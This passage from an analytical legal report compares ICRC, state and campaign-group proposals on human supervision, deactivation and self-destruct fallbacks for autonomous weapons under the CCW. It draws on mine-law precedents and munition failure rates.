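The condition for the fallback also changed. In 2024 it applied to weapons that do not allow a user to intervene and deactivate, with no mention of supervision, so a munition with a stop command but no camera would not have needed a self-destruct mechanism. In the 2025 list, it applies "where this is not feasible", and "this" seems to include supervision. The newer wording also makes it clearer that a manufacturer may not fit a timer instead of a radio link that it could have provided. The ICRC's explanation of the 2024 draft had made this less clear by joining human intervention and self-destruction with "and/or", which also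 appears in the rolling text.

Neither version expressly addresses jamming. An operator may be able to intervene by radio when a munition leaves the depot, but perhaps not when it reaches the front, where the signal may be jammed. Nobody can add a self-destruct mechanism in flight, so the sensible reading is that any weapon likely to lose its radio link needs one from the start.

The 2025 paper is also inconsistent. Its chapter on precautions repeats the 2024 fallback almost word for word, including the back-up self-deactivation feature, but its final list omits that feature. The ICRC kept both versions when it reissued the paper, dated December 2025, with a new summary that also omits the back-up. The omission is probably an abbreviation and not a change of policy, since the reissued paper still refers governments to the 2024 submission for how to draft the rules. But a negotiator who copies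 the final list would get a weaker rule.

### What the ICRC gained and what it conceded

The change made the requirement much easier for armed forces to accept. A strict reading of the 2021 clause would have ruled out a torpedo waiting on the seabed, a sensor-fused munition that finishes its search within seconds, and any autonomous drone operating under heavy jamming. All three could satisfy the 2024 version. The ICRC could also point out that CCW parties had already used the fallback's language in one of their protocols.

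The fallback fits the ICRC's principle, set out in the same submission, that IHL requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon at every stage. A commander who sets a timer before launch exercises some control over those effects. The fallback also restores the kind of fail-safe that the ICRC had proposed before 2021.

The ICRC accepted that a state may use an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators described Russian drones without antennas. The drones' makers could argue that Ukrainian jamming makes a radio link infeasible, and add a self-destruct timer. The ICRC's other limits would still forbid that attack, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature and civilians were there.

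So the other limits matter more when there is no supervisor. In 2024 the ICRC made one of them firmer by changing military objectives by nature from an example of a possible limit to the only permitted targets. But it loosened the limit on civilians. A rule to avoid "concentrations" of civilians might allow a weapon that no one can stop to be used over farmland with a few scattered houses, while the 2025 list would not.

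### Three automatic endings

The CCW's revised mine protocol, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, defines three ways for a munition to end its own operation:

- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralization: a built-in automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable, for example by locking the fuse.
- Self-deactivation: the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

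Self-destruction is the only one of these mechanisms that removes the explosive. Self-deactivation is the simplest, and it makes a good back-up because a battery runs down even if the timer has broken. The word "irreversibly" matters for drones because if a munition with a rechargeable battery runs out of power and lands in a field, someone could recharge it. On a strict reading, that munition has not self-deactivated.

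### Naval mines, landmines and cluster munitions

The oldest precedent is *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

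These rules suit modern autonomous weapons well. The hour starts when control is lost, not at launch, as a designer would want for a drone that loses its link. The rule on moorings requires a weapon to disarm once it has left the place where its user put it, and a geographic limit could do the same for a munition that drifts off course. Because the rules also cover torpedoes, which move under their own power, the precedent is not limited to stationary weapons.

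However, the convention was weak in practice. It binds the parties only if every belligerent has joined, and states without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship without contact. The article concludes that the convention still influenced customary law.

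The ICRC took the wording of its fallback from Article 6(3) of the 1996 Amended Protocol II, which covers anti-vehicle mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. States may not use these mines unless, "to the extent feasible", they have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature, designed so that the mine stops functioning as a mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC replaced "mine" with "AWS" and "placed in position" with "launched". It also removed "to the extent feasible", which makes its rule stricter. A state may use a mine without these mechanisms if they are not feasible, but under the ICRC's rule a weapon that neither a human nor a mechanism can stop would be unlawful.

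The same protocol already treats human supervision and automatic deactivation as alternatives. Under Article 5, soldiers may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that don't self-destruct or deactivate automatically if they mark, fence and monitor the area, and clear the mines before leaving. But if enemy action forces them out, the protocol excuses them from monitoring and clearance, so the mines can stay active with nobody watching them. Similarly, if an autonomous weapon could be deactivated only by radio, its operators could not stop it while the enemy jammed the link.

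States went further in the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (ICRC, 2008), which bans weapons that scatter many small explosive submunitions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Because a weapon must meet all these conditions, self-destruction and self-deactivation alone are not enough to exempt it. The exemption fits sensor-fused munitions, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons. Parties to the convention have therefore accepted compulsory self-destruction and self-deactivation for one type of autonomous weapon.

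### The standard worked through for 1,000 mines

The ICRC asks for an "effective" mechanism, but neither it nor Article 6(3) gives a failure rate. The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II does set limits, but only for anti-personnel mines. States must design these so that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days and, with the self-destruction mechanism and the back-up combined, no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

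Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet this standard.

| Mines that may still function | Day 30 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| With self-destruction only | 100 | 100 |
| With self-destruction and back-up | 100 | 1 |

The row without a back-up assumes that no mine destroys itself late. In the other row, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of the 100 mines that failed to self-destruct. On these figures, the back-up, which is missing from the ICRC's 2025 list, makes a hundredfold difference in the number of live mines after four months.

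Even the full standard is quite permissive. All 1,000 mines may be live for most of the first month, and 100 may remain live for three months after that. The figures also apply to how states design and build mines, so an army could comply and still leave more live mines in the field than the figures allow.

### How often the mechanisms fail

The best field evidence comes from the M85, a small bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. Experts widely regarded it as the most reliable of its kind, and most sources put its failure rate, the share left unexploded, below 1 per cent. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined strike sites in Lebanon and found failure rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions. These estimates were conservative because they left out cases in which a whole container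 had failed to open correctly.

Each M85 bomblet has a fuse that should set it off on impact and a delayed self-destruct mechanism in case the fuse fails. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the other, only one bomblet in 100 would be left unexploded. But the same damage often disabled both. Some bomblets were crushed as they left the shell, or broke because the shell was spinning too fast. Others collided or were hit by fragments from a nearby explosion. If this happened before the bomblet had armed, neither mechanism could work.

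Tests had not revealed the problem, partly because testers fired the bomblets onto hard ground. The impact fuse works well there, so the self-destruct mechanism was seldom needed. Testers of autonomous weapons could make a similar mistake if the weapon found its target in most of their trials.

The M85 failed less often than older American bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to the mechanism and how much to the M85's design, age, storage and manufacture.

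The evidence from American self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War is less certain. According to POGO, an American watchdog group, a reported dud rate of 0.01 per cent implied about 12 duds among 118,000 mines, but other government studies had found rates of 7 per cent and over 10 per cent. A rate of 7 per cent would mean more than 8,000 duds. POGO was drawing on the US General Accounting Office's *Military Operations* (2002), which put the wartime rate higher than expected. The Department of Defense disputed a draft of that report as inaccurate and speculative.

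A low failure rate can still leave many duds if an army uses enough munitions. *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which Norwegian People's Aid published with the re-release of its M85 study, estimates that even a 1 per cent rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. It also rejects recent claims that better self-destruct mechanisms have solved the problem. The organisation clears unexploded munitions and campaigns against cluster weapons, so it is not neutral, but this estimate depends on the number of submunitions, not on a disputed failure rate.

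A munition that no longer works as intended may still be dangerous. Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading* describes tests in which researchers put supposedly harmless, unarmed duds into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling. About 24 per cent of all the duds exploded, as did 19.4 per cent of the M85s. These duds had failed rather than deactivated themselves, so the figures do not apply directly to self-deactivated munitions, but those also keep their explosive.

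None of these rates predicts how often an autonomous drone's mechanism would fail. The M85 is a tiny mechanical device that must survive being fired from a gun, whereas a drone is larger and has electronics that its crew can test before launch. King and colleagues expressly did not assess self-destruction in advanced weapons that carry a few larger, target-seeking submunitions and have other safeguards as well. Those weapons are much closer to the ones the ICRC has in mind. The more general lesson is that designers should make sure the damage that disables the main mechanism cannot also disable the back-up.

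The study also suggests that defining the ICRC's term "effective" with a number would not be enough. King and colleagues concluded that nobody could accurately check whether cluster munitions meet a maximum failure rate, because tests predict combat performance so poorly. A treaty on autonomous weapons that included a figure might be nearly as hard to enforce as one without, which would let each state decide what is effective.

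### What a timer can and cannot replace

Even a perfectly reliable timer cannot respond to civilians who arrive before it expires, as with the families in the truck. Suppose civilian vehicles that match a munition's target profile enter its search area at random, once every four hours on average, and the munition strikes any that it finds. The chance of at least one wrongful strike in t hours of activity is 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 8 per cent for 20 minutes, 39 per cent for two hours and 86 per cent for eight hours. A supervisor who prevented four out of five wrongful strikes would reduce the two-hour figure to about 10 per cent.

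In this example, 20 minutes without a supervisor is about as risky as two hours with one. A short timer can therefore reasonably replace a supervisor where civilians are rare, which supports the ICRC's fallback for a torpedo in empty sea. On a busy road, with a matching vehicle every five minutes, the chance of a wrongful strike within 20 minutes would be 98 per cent. The timer could not make that attack safe, so the limit on civilians would have to rule it out.

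A similar problem affects the ICRC's test for the back-up feature, which is that the weapon should stop functioning when it no longer serves its military purpose. If a commander launches a munition to protect a convoy for 20 minutes and the convoy turns back after five, the munition will keep searching for 15 minutes after its purpose has ended. The commander has to express that purpose as a time limit before launch, and afterwards only someone who can still communicate with the weapon can correct the limit.

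Other automatic triggers, such as the weapon leaving its permitted area or losing contact, would not detect a bus entering that area either. A sensor that recognised buses might, but it could also misidentify them. The ICRC says that technical features such as a "sensor-based fuse" do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

### Whether the comparison with mines holds

Encapsulated torpedoes are the most similar to mines, because they also stay in place until a target comes near. If its timer fails, a torpedo may remain able to attack ships for months, so a back-up that deactivates it when its power runs out is very valuable.

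A loitering munition will run out of fuel or power within hours, whatever its timer does, so the back-up does little to shorten its search. The main remaining danger is the unexploded warhead. The place where the munition ends its flight also matters more than it does for a mine, which destroys itself where someone laid it, possibly inside a fenced area. But the ICRC's draft has no rule on where a weapon should end its operation.

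Mine law also assumes that each weapon explodes only once, but in the four-hour example an autonomous weapon with enough ammunition would make two wrongful strikes on average in eight hours. The ICRC's separate limit on the number of strikes partly addresses this.

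## What states wrote into their own proposals

Governments submitted ten working papers to the GGE in 2022 and six in 2023, and some had put forward ideas in 2021. In the papers, they broadly agree that people must stay responsible for autonomous weapons, but disagree about whether somebody must be able to stop a weapon that is already active and whether that should be a legal duty. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists five options that delegations had discussed, ranging from legally binding instruments to no further legal measures.

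None of these papers is binding. "Shall" in a draft shows what its sponsors were willing to accept as law, while "should" and "may" leave the decision to each government.

### The clauses compared

Anand and Puscas (2023) compared ten proposals from 2021 and 2022 in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Chile and Mexico introduced the earliest of these on 5 August 2021, less than three months after the ICRC published its position. In September, France and Germany outlined measures for governments to take nationally. In 2022 they and six other European states submitted a joint paper with a similar clause. Russia submitted a paper on how existing law applies.

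Argentina and others (2022), a group of 23 states that included Austria, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland, listed limits for the GGE to work on. Eleven states, seven of them Latin American, went further and proposed a text in the form of a treaty, *Draft Protocol VI* (Argentina and others, 2022). In March 2023, Austria (2023) proposed conditions that every autonomous weapon would have to meet. That same month, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (Australia and others, 2023).

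The wording for Chile and Mexico and for the European states follows Anand and Puscas.

| Proposal | Clause | Force | What stops the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile and Mexico, 2021 | "constant human supervision"; ability to "interrupt and deactivate the weapon" | "Shall", in a treaty | A human, who also checks any automatic shutdown |
| Argentina and others, 23 states, 2022 | "timely intervention and deactivation" | An example of a limit to agree on | Presumably a human |
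| Argentina and others, draft protocol, 2022 | Ability to "deactivate, terminate, or abort the operation of the weapon" | "Shall", in a treaty | A human |
| Eight European states, 2022 | "the ability to deactivate the system if and when necessary" | A condition that states would commit to | A human, "unless technically not feasible" |
| Russia, 2022 | None among its points on human control | Restates existing law | Not specified |
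| Austria, 2023 | Users able to "readjust, interrupt or deactivate a system" | "Must"; otherwise a ban | A human |
| Australia and others, 2023 | "Monitoring"; "self-destruct, self-deactivation, or self-neutralization mechanisms" | "May" and "should" | Neither is compulsory |

Most states that wanted a new treaty insisted that a human be able to stop the weapon. Those that preferred to explain existing law treated monitoring and automatic mechanisms as options. The European states took a middle position, requiring a human who could stop the weapon but allowing an exception.

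Only the 23-state paper kept the ICRC's word "timely". The draft protocol, Austria's paper and the draft articles set no time limit for stopping a weapon and no maximum number of weapons per supervisor, so they leave these practical questions about as open as the ICRC did.

### A human who can stop the weapon

Chile and Mexico wrote the most demanding clause. It would require constant supervision, which the ICRC had asked states about in 2019. The operator would also have to verify that any "auto-deactivation" features work as intended, so an automatic shutdown would be a safeguard in addition to the human operator.

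The draft protocol reaches a similar result. It defines "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and many states prefer for the human role, to include operators' ability to supervise a weapon effectively, to interact with it in a "directive or preventive" way, and to end its operation altogether. Article 3 requires each party to "institute measures" to keep such control over any weapon with autonomy, "including by remote or controlled deactivation". A government that bought a munition without a stop command would break this duty, and the draft has no exception for cases where a stop command is not feasible.

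The same article bans weapons that are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use breaks humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban applies only if both conditions are met. An unstoppable torpedo that could hit only enemy warships might then escape the ban, although its owner would still be violating the duty to keep control. The sponsors may have meant to write "or" instead. They left technical rules to a possible annex that the parties could update regularly, and rules on response times and radio links would fit there.

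Argentina and others' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), an earlier paper from nine of the eleven sponsors and Palestine, contains almost the same definition, plus a garbled sentence that the draft protocol omits. The sentence seems to mean that a lethal weapon is outside meaningful human control "by definition" if nobody has identified its targets before activation. The Roadmap also calls for all weapons with autonomy to stay under such control. Together these points would rule out most of the weapons that the ICRC wanted people to supervise, even those with a good off switch.

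The Roadmap also lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralization among the measures that "may" reduce risk, along with procedures for trained operators to deactivate functions. So these states wanted a human in charge but also saw some use in automatic mechanisms.

Austria's paper puts the duty on "those authorizing any use", who would often be commanders rather than operators. They must understand what would trigger the weapon, assess where they are using it, and limit its duration, area and number of strikes so they can judge the likely results. They must also be able to readjust, interrupt or deactivate it if "continued functioning" would take it outside the context they assessed. Austria would prohibit any autonomous weapon that cannot meet these conditions.

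The purpose of supervision is clearer in Austria's proposal than in the ICRC's clause, because Austria tied the power to stop the weapon to the judgement made before launch. But Austria did not expressly require anyone to watch the weapon in use, so a change of context could go unnoticed. It also joined the three powers with "or", so any one of them would be enough. Austria made no exception for lost communications, so on a strict reading its proposal would ban even a torpedo confined to an empty stretch of sea if the user could not communicate with it.

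### Why these states want a treaty duty

Chile and Mexico argued that the basic rules on force date from a time when people made value judgements at the moment they applied force. They think these rules still apply when a machine applies force after people have made those judgements, but are insufficient. They also objected to leaving the details to governments, because national measures would differ and there would be no international benchmark.

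The 23 states accepted that sharing national policies and good practices is useful, but said these voluntary measures are "not a replacement" for international rules. The Philippines was a sponsor of the draft protocol. Its ambassador, Evan P. Garcia, said the draft was meant to prevent machines from taking over life-or-death decisions or "reducing humans to mere data sets", according to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva. The ability to deactivate a weapon only partly meets that concern, because the weapon would still choose whom to strike unless somebody intervened.

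In 2023, all eleven sponsors of the draft protocol submitted another draft, together with Colombia, Palestine and Peru, according to UNODA's list of documents. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups, reported that papers by Pakistan and Palestine, like Austria's, called for new legal rules, including bans on weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control. Pakistan's support matters because a new treaty could bind it to a duty it has not accepted through Article 57.

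Larger groups of states spoke in more general terms. Seventy states delivered a joint statement at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, describes a regional conference that Costa Rica's government and a local organisation, FUNPADEM, held in San José in February 2023. UNA-UK (2023), a British association that supports the UN, reports that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué there. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued its own declaration in September 2023. These were political appeals rather than draft rules, so they are better evidence of how many governments wanted action than of what those governments expected a supervisor to do.

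### The European exception

In 2021 France and Germany said only that national measures "may include" the ability to deactivate a weapon. The joint paper of 2022 went further and would have parties commit to develop, buy and use autonomous weapons only if humans could, among other things, deactivate them when necessary. Both versions contain the exception "unless technically not feasible".

The word "technically" could make this exception narrower than the ICRC's later phrase "to the maximum extent feasible". Feasibility takes military considerations into account, so an army might argue that a radio link isn't feasible because it would reveal the operator's position. Under the European wording, that argument should fail if engineers could have fitted the link.

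However, when the exception applies, the European clause requires no substitute for the human. The ICRC's 2024 proposal would require a seabed torpedo beyond the reach of any signal to have a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism, while the European clause would only exempt it from the deactivation requirement. The joint paper's other conditions, including limits on time and area, would still apply.

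Like the ICRC's later wording, the exception does not address jamming, so it is unclear whether a drone that has a receiver but flies into a jammed area would qualify.

The eight states argued on legal grounds that people must be able to deactivate the weapons, so that they can exercise judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and thereby take the critical decisions over the use of force. The states were less worried about autonomy itself. France and Germany's outline would let a machine do some of the calculations involved in identifying a target, up to the point of engagement. They wanted to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

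In 2025, the same eight states, with Bulgaria, Denmark and Luxembourg, submitted a paper on the "human element", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. By November, France and Germany had also joined Austria, Mexico, Pakistan and others in a 44-state paper on the group's work (Brazil and others, 2025).

### Monitoring as one precaution among several

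The draft articles by Australia and others use "must" mostly to restate existing law, such as the ban on weapons designed to target civilians. They are much more flexible about supervision. Commanders and planners "need to assess" which precautions are feasible, and these "may include" warning civilians, monitoring the weapon or choosing a different munition. States also "should provide" controls that are easy to understand, but no article requires that a human be able to stop the weapon.

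Under the article on development, designers should consider automatic mechanisms that could protect civilians, such as self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization, to limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates. A government that considered a self-destruct mechanism and decided against it would have followed the article.

None of the seven articles includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful, although five of the six sponsors are bound by it as parties to Additional Protocol I. The omission does not release them from that duty, because under Article 7 the draft neither creates legal obligations nor authorises departures from existing ones. But the draft is meant to clarify existing law for autonomous weapons, and this duty is the rule in that law that most clearly supports an off switch. An officer who relied only on the seven articles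 would learn to weigh the expected harm before using the weapon but might never think about how to stop it.

The sponsors say that whether someone may lawfully rely on a weapon's autonomous functions can depend on how well those functions are expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. A single rule about supervision could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a munition circling over a road. The sponsors also think autonomous weapons could protect civilians better, and say commanders may need to consider using one as a precaution. On this view, a treaty that banned an accurate weapon for lacking a radio link could push an army towards a less accurate one that its lawyers had already approved.

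This is a good argument against requiring the same kind of supervision everywhere, but a weaker one against requiring supervision where it is feasible, since a feasibility test already allows for the gun. The sponsors could reply that Article 57 contains such a test, but they could have included it in their own clarification.

In a separate paper from March 2022, the United Kingdom asked how commanders "might abort the use of such systems" and how they should handle this in practice. It proposed that states answer such questions in a non-binding manual, like the San Remo Manual on war at sea.

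A simple case shows how far apart the proposals are. Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition with no radio link, to use against military trucks for 20 minutes at a time:

- Chile and Mexico would not allow it, because nobody could supervise or deactivate it.
- Austria would ban it unless the user had some other way to readjust, interrupt or deactivate it.
- The eight European states would ask whether a link was technically feasible, and it usually would be.
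- Australia and others would want testing, a legal review and some thought about a self-destruct timer, after which the army might well be free to buy it.

The last position gained supporters. Poland joined the six sponsors later in 2023, and Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by 2025, when the group submitted draft articles under the same title. That made eleven sponsors, as many as the first draft protocol had.

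### Russia, China and national discretion

Russia's 2022 paper says humanitarian law already applies in full. To secure compliance, it relies on legal training for soldiers, legal advice for commanders and the responsibility of the officer who programs the weapon or orders its use. In Anand and Puscas's comparison of what the proposals require for human control, Russia's entry is a focus on ethics in dealing with AI and includes nothing equivalent to the power to stop a weapon.

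Russia defined the weapons in question so narrowly that a power to intervene and deactivate them would have little use. Its definition covers only fully autonomous, unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A weapon might fall outside this definition because it has a human supervisor. Russia also excluded unmanned aerial vehicles and existing highly automated systems. The drones without antennas in the Zaporizhzhia attack would therefore not count, even if their software chose the final target.

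Russia said it was cautious about definitions because they should not limit technological progress or harm research on peaceful robotics and AI. It also described these weapons as prospective, so on this view a detailed rule on how people must control them would regulate technology that does not yet exist. But the definition makes them prospective by leaving out weapons already in service.

China would not ban a weapon for being impossible to terminate unless it also had four other features, including indiscriminate killing and an ability to learn beyond human expectations. For weapons it considered acceptable, China wanted each state to choose measures according to its national situation. The American-led group had taken a similar position in 2022, when it offered principles and good practices for governments to apply "as appropriate" within their national systems.

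These governments resist a common rule for partly different reasons. The American-led group thinks the right precautions depend on the weapon and the attack, Russia emphasizes freedom to develop technology, and China wants to preserve legitimate defence capabilities. Under any of these positions, a state that decided against an off switch would have to justify that decision mostly to its own lawyers and commanders.

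### What states told the Secretary-General in 2024

The UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarises governments' replies to the General Assembly's request for views. Many states stressed human control over the use of force, which they thought had to include the ability to redefine a weapon's mission and to "interrupt or deactivate the system". Several states added that nominal human input, which does not materially affect how the weapon selects or engages targets, is not enough. That would exclude the "warm body" at the console whom Hawley described.

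The replies also include the opposite view, that focusing on meaningful human control is not useful and that a single standard would be inappropriate. Even states that favoured control said its exact nature would depend on the weapon's capabilities and the context. The disagreement is partly about whether some minimum, such as a working off switch, should apply in every case.

Several states wanted to exclude certain anti-aircraft and missile defence systems from the discussion. They argued that these systems are defensive, that their software follows fixed rules instead of probabilities, and that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason to think these systems may need new rules. If states excluded them, a supervision rule would not apply to the weapons that armed forces have the most experience supervising.

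The summary does not attribute views to particular governments or count how many held each one, so it shows the range of opinion better than the level of support for each view. It also records a more modest suggestion, that states could begin by sharing good practices for maintaining human control. Supporters of a treaty could accept this as a first step, but opponents could be content to do nothing more.

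### What states took from the ICRC

The paper by 23 states is the closest in wording to the ICRC's recommendation. It first lists limits on the type of target, then limits on duration, geographical scope and scale, and then requirements for human–machine interaction that ensure effective oversight and allow "timely intervention and deactivation". These correspond to three of the ICRC's four limits. The sponsors left out the separate limit on situations of use, wrote "oversight" instead of "human supervision", and added a point about keeping operators informed and empowered.

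The wording overlaps so much that the sponsors very probably worked from the ICRC's text, which was then about a year old. They did not credit the ICRC for the clause, and in their paper they acknowledge only in general terms that it, international organisations and civil society contributed to working out the necessary rules.

The evidence for the other proposals is weaker. Chile and Mexico wanted to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. This is very close to the first ban the ICRC recommended, and their paper appeared soon after the recommendation. They also required constant supervision, which the 2021 recommendation does not, although the ICRC had mentioned the idea in 2019. The draft protocol and Austria's paper share the ICRC's aim, but the words "deactivate" and "interrupt" are too common to show where they came from. The ICRC had also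 been using the language of supervision and deactivation in Geneva for several years by then, so states could have picked it up in the meetings.

Governments that opposed a treaty also proposed text that partly resembles the ICRC's. The American-led draft articles mention types of targets and "duration, geographical scope, and scale", but as matters for designers to consider. Whether or not the sponsors took these categories from the ICRC, they included no equivalent of its fourth limit, which would have required that a human be able to intervene.

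States' borrowing from the ICRC is easier to document for its definition of an autonomous weapon than for its recommendation on supervision. According to the Secretary-General's summary, some states drew on the ICRC's working definition. A government could use that definition without accepting anything the ICRC recommended about supervision.

There is also evidence that states influenced the ICRC. After the GGE's May 2023 session, the ICRC (2023) said that some elements of more specific rules could come from states' concrete proposals. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC cited Austria's paper and a draft protocol by states as examples in a passage about human control. States had also linked self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation to autonomous weapons at least two years before the ICRC proposed its own fallback, although the ICRC took its wording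 from the 1996 mine protocol.

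## What campaign groups asked for instead or as well

Campaign groups agreed with most of the ICRC's 2021 recommendations but paid little attention to the supervision clause. Article 36, a British group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapon reviews, welcomed the ICRC's position that May. It listed the two bans but summarised the four limits as "other regulations". The group was pleased that the ICRC had combined bans with regulations. It thought the debate had struggled for years with unstable terminology and people talking past each other.

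The same article cited a UN panel's report that munitions used in Libya in March 2020 were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Their operators might therefore not have been able to call them back. Article 36 gave the report as a reason to regulate such weapons urgently, but did not connect it with the ICRC's request for timely intervention.

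### Meaningful human control

The campaigns' main demand was "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 coined. In a paper for the April 2016 expert meeting in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) based it on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding why, does not really control the weapon. The word "meaningful" stood for a threshold that states still had to define.

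The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", because the law requires people to judge each attack. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as a single attack. A commander might release munitions over a whole province for a day, call it one attack, and make one judgement instead of the dozens officers would once have made. It also reasoned that, in equally complex surroundings, using a weapon over a larger area or for a longer period always makes its effects harder to predict and so reduces control.

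This idea originally included the ability to stop a weapon. One of the paper's four key elements included "a potential for timely intervention", which Article 36 thought might be necessary for weapons that operate over a longer period. In a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2018), the scholar Elke Schwarz listed the ability to intervene in time among the features that organisations including Article 36 and the ICRC had proposed.

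In November 2017, the campaign group Article 36 turned human supervision and intervention into questions for officials who review new weapons. It said they should ask what information the weapon can report back, whether this is enough for a commander to judge if the weapon should continue, and whether the commander can deactivate it or change its parameters.

The element is missing from the treaty rules that Article 36 proposed seven years later in *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024). The rules would require users to understand the weapon, including what triggers it, to evaluate the place where they will use it, and to limit how long and over what area it operates. The group would ban weapons that people cannot use in this way, and all those that target people. It would allow missile defences such as Iron Dome and Aegis, because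 their users understand what triggers them and control where and for how long they operate. The ICRC had stressed that humans supervise nearly all such systems and can deactivate them, but Article 36 did not give this as a reason for allowing them.

### What each group wrote in 2024

Article 36 submitted the treaty rules in reply to the General Assembly's request for views. Four other groups replied. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch published their submissions in full, and the United Nations (2024) printed those of two groups with more technical backgrounds, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) and the Future of Life Institute. ICRAC, founded in 2009, consists of experts in fields such as robotics, law and philosophy. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on the governance of new technology.

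| Group | Clause on stopping an active weapon | Main conditions for weapons that stay legal |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | None | Users understand the weapon and the context, and limit its duration and area |
| Stop Killer Robots | None | The same, and the weapon is predictable and reliable |
| Human Rights Watch | None | Users can understand the weapon; it is predictable and reliable; limits on time and space |
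| ICRAC | "have the means and knowledge required for a rapid suspension of an action" | Full awareness of the target area, enough time, and limits on targets, time, space and scale |
| Future of Life Institute | "to effectively supervise, and to, in a timely manner, intervene, and, where appropriate, deactivate" | Only military objectives by nature; limits on place, time, situation and number of strikes |

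The Future of Life Institute took its clause almost word for word from the ICRC's draft of two months earlier, including the qualifier "to the maximum extent feasible", but left out the ICRC's fallback of self-destruction or self-neutralization. The Institute's clause therefore requires no substitute where a human cannot stop the weapon, and neither does the European states' clause of 2022.

In August 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* reduced the regulations to "time, spatial and geographical limits". This short summary left out human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapons in time, although the guide warns of "flash wars", in which opposing systems react to each other and escalate "without human override".

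Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 did not propose such a clause, but they did not reject the idea. Stop Killer Robots listed its conditions "among other requirements", and Human Rights Watch said that its list was not necessarily complete. Article 36 wanted a short treaty with general rules, which governments would later use to assess particular technologies. Article 36's 2017 questions about deactivation would fit into those assessments. The three positions are not independent, because Article 36 and Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, of which ICRAC is also a member.

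ICRAC was the strictest of the five. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, its chair, Sharkey (2018), ranked five levels of human control, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack to a weapon that needs no human involvement. He rejected the level at which software selects the target and a person has a short time to veto the attack, which describes a supervised gun in automatic mode fairly well. He argued that the time pressure leaves the person no room to doubt the software's choice, and that letting an attack go ahead unless someone objects undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

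Yet Sharkey also made "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" one of his five necessary conditions for meaningful control. He thought people must be able to stop an attack, but that this cannot make up for failing to think about the target beforehand. Read literally, his guidelines would rule out every weapon that the ICRC defines as autonomous. By 2024 ICRAC had endorsed the ICRC's approach, which would keep some of these weapons legal. But ICRAC also repeated Sharkey's conditions with small changes and added that many autonomous weapons cannot meet them.

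### Why a campaign might give a stop button little weight

In May 2025 the GGE Chair asked whether human control has to be direct, and his background paper seemed to treat "kill switches" as an example of direct control. Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that how meaningful a kill switch's control is depends on how much time the operator has to intervene.

A campaigner could go further and argue that a stop button makes an unacceptable weapon easier to defend. Suppose a defence ministry wants a munition that finds people by their body heat. If the munition has a stop button, the ministry can tell parliament that a human is always in control, even though the software picks the victims and the operator has eight seconds to stop it. None of the five groups used this argument against a stop requirement in 2024, but it fits what several of them believe. Stop Killer Robots, for example, would ban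 weapons that target people even if someone had meaningful control over them, because it thinks such weapons reduce people to objects.

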